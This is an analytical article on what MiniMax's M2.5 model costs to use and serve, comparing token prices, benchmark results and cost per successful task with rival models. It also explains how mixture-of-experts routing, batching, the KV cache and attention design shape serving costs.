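A customer can avoid part of the change by staying on M2.5. Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much as M2.5 for the bug fix, but that comparison is between a new model and an old one.

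American companies now undercut MiniMax among the cheapest models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at a third of M3's input price and less than half its output price. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI attributed the low prices to improvements in caching and in how it runs its models, and called them permanent. Anthropic has since matched those prices with Claude Haiku 5.5, at least for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

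Chinese companies also compete with MiniMax on price. In Franzen's price table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs the same as M3 at peak hours and half as much at other times, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. MiniMax's newest model, M3.1 Flash, is cheaper than M3, but the company's billing example implies an output price of about $0.60, still above Luna's.

Luna and Haiku 5.5 aren't direct substitutes for M3 in every job. OpenAI recommends Luna for narrow tasks such as summarising text and answering simple questions, and Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 in similar terms. OpenAI aims Sol at routine coding and agent work. Someone choosing a model for a coding agent would therefore more likely compare M3 with Sol, and choosing M3 would save them about two thirds per token rather than nine tenths.

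## Does a cheaper token mean cheaper finished work?

A cheaper token usually does mean cheaper finished work. In independent tests that gave both models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost between 2.7 and 20 times as much as M2.5. But M2.5 failed more often at many kinds of work. If a person has to check every result, Opus can be cheaper overall even when each check costs only a few dollars.

### The bill for a whole test suite

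Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running each model through its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of coding, agent work and scientific reasoning when M2.5 came out. Running M2.5 through the index cost $125, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026). Opus 4.6 cost $2,486 and GPT-5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting cost $2,304, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

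| | Index score | Output tokens | Charge for output | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 42 | 56 million | $67 | $125 |
| M2.7 | 50 | 87 million | $104 | $175 |
| GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning | ~51 | 130 million | $1,820 | $2,304 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ~53 | 58 million | $1,450 | $2,486 |

The charge for output is the number of output tokens times the list price. Scores marked with a tilde are widely quoted but less certain than the rest.

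M2.5 kept its price advantage because it wrote about as much as Opus. The whole run cost 20 times as much on Opus, almost the same as the ratio of their output prices.

GPT-5.2's output tokens cost 44% less than those of Opus, but it generated more than twice as many, so its run was only 7% cheaper. Its output price was 12 times that of M2.5, and its run cost 18 times as much.

MiniMax's original M2 used 120 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the most of any model. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) noted that this reduced its price advantage. The index used different tests at that time, so the figure isn't directly comparable with M2.5's 56 million. The earlier M2.1 used 58 million on the same tests as M2.5. GLM-4.7, another Chinese open-weight model, also scored 42 but used 167 million tokens, as Artificial Analysis reported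 at M2.5's launch.

The token count rose again with M2.7, which generated 55% more tokens than M2.5. Its run cost $50 more, a 40% increase, even though MiniMax had not changed the headline prices. M2.7 also scored eight points higher. It was still cheap for its quality, since GLM-5 had the same score of 50 and its run cost $547.

However, the cost of the index run is a poor guide to what an agent costs. Output made up 54% of M2.5's bill for the index but about a fifth of the bill for the 55-step bug fix in the previous section, so the cost of a coding task has to be measured separately.

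### A tenth of the cost of Opus?

MiniMax claimed in its launch announcement that M2.5's total cost per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was "only 10% that of Claude Opus 4.6". The company didn't give either cost in dollars or say how many tokens Opus had used.

The earlier estimate for M2.5 allows a rough check of MiniMax's claim. It was 3.52 million tokens per task, about 137,000 of them output, with 90% of the input from the cache. At that usage, a task costs $0.36 on the standard version of M2.5 and $0.62 on Lightning. It would cost $6.63 on Opus with the same number and mix of tokens. The standard version would then cost 5% as much as Opus, and Lightning 9%, or 8% at its launch price. MiniMax's claim would be fair, and would slightly understate the saving, if the two models did use similar numbers of tokens.

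They probably don't. The best evidence comes from SWE-rebench (2026), a test of bug fixing and similar programming tasks. The cloud company that runs it explains in Nebius' *SWE-rebench* that it regularly adds new tasks from live software projects and gives every model the same agent software. On 57 problems from February 2026, the results were:

| Per problem | Cost | Tokens | Share from cache | Solved |
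|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | $0.13 | 2.33 million | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.12 | 1.30 million | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | $0.62 | 1.01 million | 78.3% | 64.4% |

M2.5 cost 12% as much as Opus, very close to MiniMax's figure. Its average token was about 15 times cheaper, but it used 79% more tokens, so the job was only 8.6 times cheaper. The job was 4.8 times cheaper than with GPT-5.2. The cache share also suggests that 90% was a reasonable guess.

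Other testers got quite different ratios:

| Source | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus relative to M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, whole index | $125 | $2,486 | 19.9 |
| Estimate above, same tokens for both | $0.36 | $6.63 | 18.6 |
| OpenHands, several kinds of programming | not given | not given | about 13 |
| MiniMax's claim | not given | not given | 10 |
| SWE-rebench, recent problems | $0.13 | $1.12 | 8.6 |
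| Vals AI, SWE-Bench Verified | $0.46 | $1.22 | 2.7 |

OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, gives only an approximate ratio in *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). MiniMax had given OpenHands early access to the model.

The low ratio in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is probably due to a difference in caching. Vals AI, which tests models independently, doesn't list M2.5's token count, but for M2.1, which had the same list prices, it gives 1.44 million tokens and a cost of $0.44. That is 31 cents per million tokens, just above the full price of new input. Opus averaged about $1 per million, a fifth of its normal input price, so it must have had a large cache discount. It looks as if Vals AI paid the full rate for nearly everything M2.1 read, and M2.5's similar cost suggests that it did so for M2.5 too.

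Some customers would have the same experience, because caching depends on the provider they use. On SWE-rebench, DeepSeek V3.2 cost $0.75 per problem, almost six times as much as M2.5, despite its lower list prices. Only 16% of its tokens came from the cache, most likely because the testers' serving software ran short of memory and kept discarding stored text. The original M2 cost $0.44 per problem in late 2025, apparently through OpenRouter, a reseller that didn't support caching for it at the time. GPT-5-Codex cost $0.51, although OpenAI charged about five times as much for its input and ten times as much for its output.

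The agent software also affects the cost. Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per problem in SWE-rebench's standard agent and $4.91 in Claude Code, where it used 3.06 million tokens and solved fewer problems. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its main SWE-Bench Verified result, so $6.63 is a plausible cost for Opus in that test even though other testers paid much less.

Still, a large difference in token prices usually outweighs a difference in the number of tokens. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found this among newer models. Of the models that ran in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 cost the most although it read the fewest tokens, and DeepSeek V4 cost the least although it wrote the most. Input tokens outnumbered output tokens by more than twenty to one in every setting, and the ratio seems to have been similar for M2.5.

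### Where M2.5 matched Opus and where it fell behind

A cheap attempt saves money only if it succeeds often enough. On SWE-Bench Verified, M2.5 seems to have been about as good as Opus, though its score depends on who ran the test. MiniMax reported 80.2%. The team behind the benchmark ran it again in February with its own simple agent, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 75.8% for M2.5, 75.6% for Opus 4.6 and 72.8% for GPT-5.2. Vals AI used the same agent and got 74.2% for M2.5 and 78.2% for Opus, a difference of 20 of the 500 tasks.

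The test is narrow, however. All its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and 231 of the 500 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The bugs and their fixes have been public for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training. On the newer problems in SWE-rebench, Opus was 10.7 points ahead. The standard errors were about 2 points for M2.5 and 0.7 for Opus, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. M2.5 also wasn't the best model at its price on SWE-rebench. Step-3.5-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 59.6% of the problems at $0.14 each.

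M2.7 solved 51.9% of these problems, no better than M2.5 despite its higher index score. It cost $0.24 per problem, $0.11 more than M2.5. Most of the increase probably comes from the price of cached input, which MiniMax doubled for M2.7. At the old rate, M2.7 would have cost about $0.16 per problem.

MiniMax published a broader comparison in its technical report. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* is mainly about M2.7, but it includes M2.5's scores alongside those of Opus 4.6:

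| Test | Kind of work | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | repairs across many software projects | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| VIBE-Pro | building complete applications | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | repairs to professional software | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| BrowseComp | finding information on the web | 76.3 | 84.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | hard tasks on the command line | 51.7 | 65.4 |
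| NL2Repo | writing a whole software project from a description | 26.6 | 43.7 |
| GDPval-AA | office documents and analysis | 35.0 | 55.0 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | financial models in Excel | 33.8 | 69.0 |

M2.5 was close to Opus at repairing existing code, the task MiniMax used for its price comparison. It was far behind at command-line tasks, writing a software project from scratch and office work. MiniMax had advertised M2.5 for office work in particular, reporting that it won 59% of comparisons with "other mainstream models" in an internal test.

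The GDPval-AA scores are rescaled ratings, not percentages of tasks completed. Artificial Analysis has a judge compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one, then turns the results into Elo ratings. M2.5 was rated 1203 and Opus 1606. Subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, as Artificial Analysis does for a newer test of office work, gives 35% and 55%. Under the usual Elo formula, a 403-point gap means the judge would prefer Opus's work about nine times out of ten, so the gap is wider than it looks from the rescaled scores.

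The other large gaps are less certain. MiniMax designed Finance Modeling Pro itself, and the scores come from experts' marking criteria, so 33.8 doesn't mean M2.5 got a third of the models right. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax took some rivals' scores from their developers' reports. MiniMax also had a reason not to flatter M2.5, because a low score made M2.7's improvement look bigger. M2.7 scored 57.0 on the finance test with the same basic design, so M2.5's weakness there probably had more to do with its training than its size.

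OpenHands had a good impression of M2.5 in everyday use. The model came fourth on the company's index of programming work, behind the Opus models and GPT-5.2 Codex, and it finished every task the testers gave it, sometimes after some back-and-forth. But it once sent code to the wrong branch of a project, and it occasionally failed to mark its answer in the required format. Such mistakes use few tokens, but someone has to notice them.

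### What the 88% hallucination rate means

M2.5 had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partly correct answers and refusals to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know, not how often it is wrong across all questions.

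M2.5 answered 25% of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, 75 were left, and it gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or 66. The other MiniMax models did as follows:

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.1 | 22 | 52 | 26 |
| M2.5 | 25 | 66 | 9 |
| M2.7 | ~26 | ~25 | ~49 |

The figures for M2.7 follow from its hallucination rate of 34% and its overall score of +1 (correct answers minus wrong ones). M2.5 gave three more correct answers than M2.1 and 14 more wrong ones. M2.7 gave hardly more correct answers than M2.5 but declined to answer far more often.

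High rates were common at the time. VentureBeat reported 88% and 85% for two of Google's models, 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. The test's questions are also very hard. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, only three leading models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. In everyday use, M2.5 would be wrong in far fewer than two out of three answers, and an agent that can look things up in files or on the web has less need to guess.

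The result matters for cost because wrong answers that look right are expensive to find. The customer has to check a guess or bear the consequences if it is wrong, whereas an answer of "I don't know" lets them ask someone else immediately.

### The cost of a success

Checking a repair in SWE-Bench Verified costs almost nothing, because a program tests it automatically. But a company whose agent writes contracts or financial models usually needs a person to read the result, and that person's time can easily cost more than the tokens.

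*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a simple measure for comparing models, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds half of the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. The cost of checking can be added, since someone has to check every attempt, including the failures:

cost per success = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

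As an illustration, one can combine the task costs estimated above, $0.36 for M2.5 and $6.63 for Opus, with their success rates on Terminal-Bench, 51.7% and 65.4%:

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cost per success, M2.5 | Cost per success, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.69 | $10.14 |
| $5 | $10.36 | $17.79 |
| $23 | $45 | $45 |
| $50 | $97 | $87 |

If checking is free, M2.5 is almost 15 times cheaper per success. Its advantage shrinks quickly as checking gets more expensive, and Opus becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $23, or 14 minutes of a software engineer's time at $100 an hour.

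The break-even point comes from setting the two costs per success equal. If the cheap model costs *m*₁ per attempt and succeeds at a rate of *p*₁, and the expensive one has *m*₂ and *p*₂, the two are equally good value when a check costs

(*p*₁*m*₂ − *p*₂*m*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

The denominator is the gap between the success rates, so the smaller the gap, the more a check must cost before Opus is worth its price. If M2.5 succeeds at least as often as Opus, as it did in the SWE-Bench team's own run, M2.5 is cheaper however much a check costs.

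The $23 figure is only a rough estimate, because it combines costs from one benchmark with success rates from another. SWE-rebench provides both for the same problems. Using its figures, Opus becomes cheaper when a check costs more than about $4.90, or three minutes of the same engineer's time. That threshold would be about $6.40 if M2.5's true success rate were one standard error higher, and about $4 if it were one standard error lower. The threshold is much lower than $23 mainly because Opus cost only 99 cents more per attempt than M2.5 in this test, so choosing M2.5 saves little money to spend on checking.

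The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier attempts have failed. If this were true, M2.5 would solve 98% of the SWE-rebench problems at least once in five attempts, but it solved 63.2%. M2.5 seems to solve many problems fairly reliably and others hardly at all, and retrying doesn't help much with the harder ones. Opus has the same limitation, since five attempts raised its result only from 65.3% to 70.2%.

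Whether retries are worth it therefore depends on whether a program or a person checks the results. Five attempts with M2.5 cost at most 65 cents and solve nearly as many problems as one attempt with Opus, which costs $1.12. This is a good deal if a program can recognise the correct solution. If a person has to review each attempt, they may read five failed fixes for the same bug and still have to fix it themselves.

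A company can also try M2.5 first and give only its failures to Opus. On the SWE-rebench figures, the average model cost would be $0.13 plus 45.4% of $1.12, or about $0.64 per problem. That is 43% less than using Opus for everything, and it should solve at least as many problems, because a problem counts as solved if either model solves it. But it needs 1.45 checks per problem instead of one, so it saves nothing once a check costs more than about $1.06.

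Newer models have made the choice easier, because a higher price no longer reliably means a higher success rate. In the robotics study, Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much as either Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, but on one of the main measures it succeeded only 64% of the time, against 81% for Opus 5 and 77% for Opus 5.5. By September 2026, Vals AI listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 93% on SWE-Bench Verified for 4 cents per task, DeepSeek V4 Flash at 88.8% for one cent, and MiniMax's own M3 at 75% for 42 cents. M2.5 would be three times as expensive as Luna even at the 13 cents it cost in SWE-rebench with caching. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the best ones now solve nearly all of it.

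## How do 10 billion active parameters make a token cheaper?

M2.5 does about one twenty-third as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of the same total size. It needs as much memory, though, so on a busy server the saving is large only when the provider processes many hundreds of tokens together. The active-parameter count also leaves out the computation needed to attend to earlier text, which makes up most of the work in long agent tasks.

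### One token's path through the model

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the model as a stack of 62 layers. A token enters the first layer as a list of 3,072 numbers, and each layer updates the list in two stages. The attention stage brings in information from earlier tokens. The expert stage then processes the token on its own:

1. A router computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of the layer's 256 experts.
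2. It adds a correction to each score. The model learns these corrections in training, and they stop a few popular experts from getting most of the work.
3. It picks the eight experts with the highest results.
4. Each of the eight turns the 3,072 numbers into 1,536 and then back into 3,072.
5. The layer combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and passes the result on.

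M2.5's router scores each expert separately, which MiniMax says made training smoother. In the older "softmax" method, raising one expert's score lowers the others.

The next layer has its own router and its own 256 experts. After the last layer, the token has passed through 496 of the model's 15,872 experts. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary of 200,064, picks the next token and repeats the process for it, usually with a different set of experts.

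*MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the model's published settings in enough detail to calculate the parameter count. Each expert consists of three grids of 3,072 by 1,536 numbers, or 14.2 million parameters in total.

| Part of the model | Total parameters | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 224.7 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Attention | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
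| Routers | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Vocabulary tables | 1.2 billion | left out |
| Total | 228.7 billion | 9.8 billion |

The total matches the 228.7 billion parameters in the files on Hugging Face, which is slightly fewer than the 229.9 billion in the technical report. MiniMax's figure of 9.8 billion active parameters matches only if it excludes the vocabulary tables. Including the table that scores the next token would raise it to 10.4 billion, so "about 10 billion" is fair with or without that table.

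### Why the experts are small

MiniMax could have reached the same active share with fewer, larger experts. It compared the two options by training two small models on 500 billion tokens each, with 2 billion of their 17.8 billion parameters active. One model had 32 experts and used two per token. The other had 128 experts, each about a quarter of the size, and used eight per token.

| Test | 32 large experts | 128 small experts |
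|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

The small experts scored higher on every test, by a clear margin in mathematics and programming and by less than a point elsewhere. MiniMax attributes this to the greater number of ways they can be combined. A router that picks two experts out of 32 has 496 possible combinations, while one that picks eight out of 128 has about 1.4 trillion. M2.5's routers each have about 410 trillion.

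This improvement doesn't increase the arithmetic per token, because both models use a sixteenth of their experts at a time. But the experiment provides little evidence about how sparse a model can be before its quality suffers. The test models used 11% of their parameters per token, while M2.5 uses only 4%. MiniMax also didn't compare M2.5 with a dense model, so it's unclear how much better a dense 230-billion-parameter model would have been.

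### Arithmetic shrinks but memory doesn't

Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses this rule to model serving costs. At that rate, M2.5 needs about 20 billion operations per token, while a dense model with the same total number of parameters would need 460 billion.

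The provider still has to hold every expert in memory. M2.5 stores nearly all its parameters in 8 bits, or one byte, each, so they take up about 230 GB. The more common 16-bit format would take twice as much. In its deployment guide, MiniMax asks for 220 GB, probably because it counts in binary gigabytes, which are slightly larger. It suggests at least four chips with 96 GB each. A dense model with 10 billion parameters would fit on one such chip and leave most of the memory free.

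Besides storing the weights, a chip has to move them from its main memory to its computing units every time it uses them. In Erdil's simplest model, each step takes as long as the slower of two jobs, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic. When a server generates text for a single user, reading takes far longer, so the computing units sit idle most of the time.

### Why cheap serving needs many users

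Providers therefore serve many users at once. According to *RaMP* (2026), a paper on speeding up mixtures of experts, serving software runs one pass at a time over all active requests. Each pass handles one token for every request that is generating output. These tokens form a batch and share the work of reading the weights.

In a dense model, every token in the batch needs the same weights, so one read serves everyone. In a mixture of experts, different tokens need different experts, and the server has to read every expert that at least one token needs. The chance that a token skips a particular expert in M2.5 is 1 − 8/256. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, a batch of *B* tokens needs this share of the experts in each layer:

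1 − (1 − 8/256)^*B*

The table applies this formula to the parameter counts above. It includes the attention weights, which every batch uses, but not the vocabulary tables.

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts needed | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 53 GB | 6.6 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 146 GB | 4.6 GB |
| 64 | 87% | 198 GB | 3.1 GB |
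| 128 | 98% | 224 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 227 GB | 0.2 GB |

A small batch doesn't help much. Eight users need more than five times as many weights as one, so sharing reduces the reading per user by only about a third. Once the batch is large enough to need nearly all the experts, extra users add little to the amount the server reads per step. Going from 64 users to 1,024 adds only 15%.

M2.5 is thus like a small model in some respects and like a large one in others:

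| | Dense, 10 billion | M2.5 | Dense, 230 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 20 billion | 20 billion | 460 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 10 GB | 230 GB | 230 GB |
| Weights read per token, 1 user | 10 GB | 10 GB | 230 GB |
| Weights read per token, 128 users | 0.08 GB | 1.7 GB | 1.8 GB |

With 128 users, M2.5 reads almost as much as the large dense model. Its low arithmetic helps only when arithmetic limits the server's speed, and that takes a very large batch. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, estimate that a chip can do the arithmetic for roughly 100 to 200 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit for a dense model at a batch of that size. In Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, each expert gets only one token in 16, so the batch has to be at least about 1,600. Each expert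 in M2.5 gets one in 32, which raises the minimum to about 3,200.

M2.5's cost advantage over a dense model of the same size therefore varies a lot with the number of users. For one user, M2.5 is about 23 times cheaper because it reads so few experts. At around 100 users, the advantage almost disappears because both models have to read nearly all their weights. At 1,000 users, M2.5 is about five to ten times cheaper because only the dense model has reached its arithmetic limit. The advantage returns to the full factor of 23 at several thousand users. These rough estimates ignore attention and the time chips spend communicating, but they suggest that M2.5's design suits a provider with a lot of traffic much better than a company running the model for a few dozen employees.

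The estimates also assume even routing. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) checked the formula on DeepSeek-R1, which also uses eight of 256 experts. The formula predicts about 57 experts for a batch of eight and 163 for a batch of 32, and the paper reports that both closely matched its measurements. For a batch of 64, the paper reports 95% of the experts, somewhat more than the 87% the formula predicts.

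Other models fit the formula less well. *RaMP* describes real routing as "far from balanced". With the batch size set to 256, *FluxMoE* (2026) measured nearly 100% of experts in use for GLM-4.5 but only a little over 70% for Qwen3-Next, for which the formula predicts 99%. Part of the difference arose because the server ran out of memory before the batch reached its full size. Uneven routing lowers cost because the server reads fewer experts, but if the experts are spread over several chips, it also raises cost because the chips with less work have to wait for the busiest one.

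Several research groups have tried to reduce the number of experts used by a batch. *BASE* (2026) limits how many experts the server may read and works out which omissions would change the output least. Oncescu and colleagues keep each token's most important experts and replace the rest with experts that other tokens in the batch already use. With a batch of 16, this made the expert layers 39% faster on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 15% faster on one with 235 billion, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The larger model is close to M2.5 in size. It is unclear whether MiniMax does anything similar.

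### Why input is cheaper than output

A large batch is much easier to get when processing input, because the server knows the whole prompt from the start and can process thousands of its tokens in the same pass. Output normally has to be generated one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. M2.5 can draft a few tokens ahead, but it still needs many passes to write a long answer.

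For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the server could read all the weights once, or about 0.02 GB per token. Generating an output token in a batch of 64 requires reading 3.1 GB, more than a hundred times as much. Apart from attention, the arithmetic per token is the same in both cases. Output therefore costs more to serve mainly because of memory reads, which helps explain why MiniMax charges four times as much for it as for input.

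The low number of active parameters matters most for new input. A long prompt keeps the computing units busy even if the provider has only a few users, so cutting the arithmetic cuts the cost almost directly. Agents read at least 25 times as much as they write, so M2.5's design suits them well in this respect.

Servers often process prompts and generate output in the same pass. *RaMP* describes how serving software can split a long prompt into pieces and process each piece alongside other users' output tokens. The output tokens then use weights that the server had to read for the prompt anyway.

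### What the active parameters leave out

These figures cover only the work the model does with its parameters. The model also has to compare each new token with the earlier text, and this work grows with the length of the conversation.

In each layer, the attention stage computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The key is a list of numbers that determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information it contributes. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in a "KV cache" instead of recomputing them.

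In each layer, M2.5 makes 48 comparisons in parallel, each with its own query head. Every six query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the cache to a sixth of the size it would otherwise be. This technique, called grouped-query attention, is very common, and Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* considers several of the model's design choices fairly conventional on their own. Each token still adds 62 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value), or about 127,000 values, to the cache. At 8 bits per value, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 12.7 GB, more than all the active parameters do.

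The arithmetic also grows with the context. By Erdil's formula, attention takes 4 × 62 layers × 48 heads × 128 numbers per head, or about 1.5 million operations, for each earlier token. Beyond a context of about 13,000 tokens, attention takes more operations than the 20 billion for the active parameters. The hypothetical bug fix from the first section passes that length at its third step.

The table shows the work for one output token in a batch of 64, with an 8-bit cache:

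| Length of the conversation | Operations, parameters | Operations, attention | Weights read | KV cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 20 billion | 15 billion | 3.1 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 28,000 tokens | 20 billion | 43 billion | 3.1 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 20 billion | 152 billion | 3.1 GB | 12.7 GB |
| 196,608 tokens (maximum) | 20 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 GB | 25.0 GB |

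With 100,000 tokens of context, attention accounts for almost 90% of the arithmetic and 80% of the memory traffic. A dense model with the same attention would need about 612 billion operations per token, compared with M2.5's 172 billion, so the 23-fold saving shrinks to less than fourfold.

A larger batch doesn't help with this part of the cost. The weights are the same for all users, but each conversation has its own cache, and the server has to read every one of them at each step. (Conversations that begin with the same instructions can share that part.)

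The cache also limits how large the batch can get. MiniMax estimates in its deployment guide that four 96 GB chips have room for 400,000 tokens of cache, and eight 144 GB chips for up to 3 million. These figures are consistent with a 16-bit cache, which takes 240 GB per million tokens. Eight of the larger chips could serve about 1,000 users with 3,000 tokens each, about 107 agents at the tenth step of the bug fix, or 30 agents with 100,000 tokens each. An 8-bit cache would double the number of users or agents, but a batch of agents would still be far below the 3,200 tokens at which arithmetic becomes the limit.

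*FluxMoE* shows how much this restriction can reduce a server's output. The system compresses the weights of idle layers to make room for more cache. On GLM-4.5, this let the server handle 17.6 times as many requests at once in one test, and it produced up to 7.2 times as much output as the standard software. A provider can also add more chips that share a single copy of the weights. This leaves most of the added memory free for the cache, but the provider must pay for the extra chips by the hour.

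### Why MiniMax kept full attention

M2.5 uses full attention in all 62 layers, so every token can draw on every earlier one. An earlier MiniMax model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, which needs less computation. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so the computation for each new token stays the same however long the text gets.

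In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why MiniMax went back to full attention. Sun wrote that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at complex, multi-step reasoning. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun wasn't sure that these tests would predict performance in still larger models, or that there were no other hidden weaknesses.

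Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding errors, which made it harder to store at low precision, and its software was less mature. MiniMax had yet to make it work well with cached input and with drafting tokens in advance. Sun thought these problems were solvable, but MiniMax had not solved them in time for M2.

MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which some of the layers look back only a limited distance. It converted versions of M2 to this design and continued their training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The top half of the table shows the results of this training, and the bottom half shows results after fine-tuning for conversation and agent work:

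| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER CWE, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translation into English, using a grammar book) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixing) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
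| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

RULER CWE asks a model to find the most common words in a long list. Sliding windows made no difference to the score at 32,000 tokens but lowered it by 18 points at 128,000. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics didn't fall, so a company that relied on the usual short tests would have missed the problem. The agent results were more mixed, and the version with sliding windows scored higher on some of the shorter tasks.

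The experiment is stronger evidence against switching a model to sliding windows late in training than against sliding windows in general. According to Sun, a model learns early in training how to find things in distant text, and later training can hardly change this. A model that used sliding windows from the start might do better, and Sun pointed readers to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma as examples to study.

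MiniMax changed its approach to attention again with M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component scores the blocks, and each group of query heads then attends only to the 16 most relevant ones, or at most 2,048 tokens. In a test model with 109 billion parameters, this reduced attention arithmetic 28.4-fold at a context of a million tokens, and the model did about as well as one with full attention. At that length, on Nvidia's H800 chips, it processed input 14.2 times faster and generated output 7.6 times faster.

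M3 uses this method in 57 of its 60 layers and has about 23 billion active parameters out of 428 billion, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Although M3 has more than twice as many active parameters as M2.5, MiniMax sells both at the same headline prices. A customer therefore can't infer a token's price from the number of active parameters alone.

### M2.5 doesn't use Lightning Attention

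The settings published with M2.5 specify full attention for every layer. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* (2026) and the model's page in NVIDIA's online catalogue (2026) wrongly give the architecture as "Mixture of Experts (MoE) with Lightning Attention", which the technical report also contradicts. NVIDIA's description also lists the numbers of total and active parameters as "Undisclosed", although MiniMax had published both.

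The mistake may come from MiniMax's earlier models or from the name M2.5-Lightning. MiniMax uses that name only for the faster version, and it has nothing to do with attention.

MiniMax-M1, which did use Lightning Attention in most of its layers, needs 38.2 GB of memory per million tokens of context, according to MiniMax's deployment guide for M1. M2.5 needs 240 GB, more than six times as much, so someone who relied on NVIDIA's description could buy far too little memory for long conversations.

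### Why cached input is cheap

The KV cache uses a lot of memory, but it makes the discount on cached input possible. When an agent sends its history again, the server can load the stored keys and values and skip nearly all the processing of those tokens.

At the tenth step of the bug fix, for example, 26,000 of the request's 28,000 tokens were already in the previous request. Processing all 28,000 would take about 1,150 trillion operations. With the cache, the server processes only the 2,000 new tokens, which takes about 120 trillion operations, or 89% less. The customer's charge for input falls 84%, from 0.84 cents to 0.14 cents.

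Cached tokens still use the provider's compute and memory. The new tokens attend to all 26,000 cached ones, which accounts for about two thirds of the remaining arithmetic. The provider also has to store 3.3 GB of keys and values (at 8 bits) between requests. If it keeps them on the chip, they take up space that other users' conversations could use.

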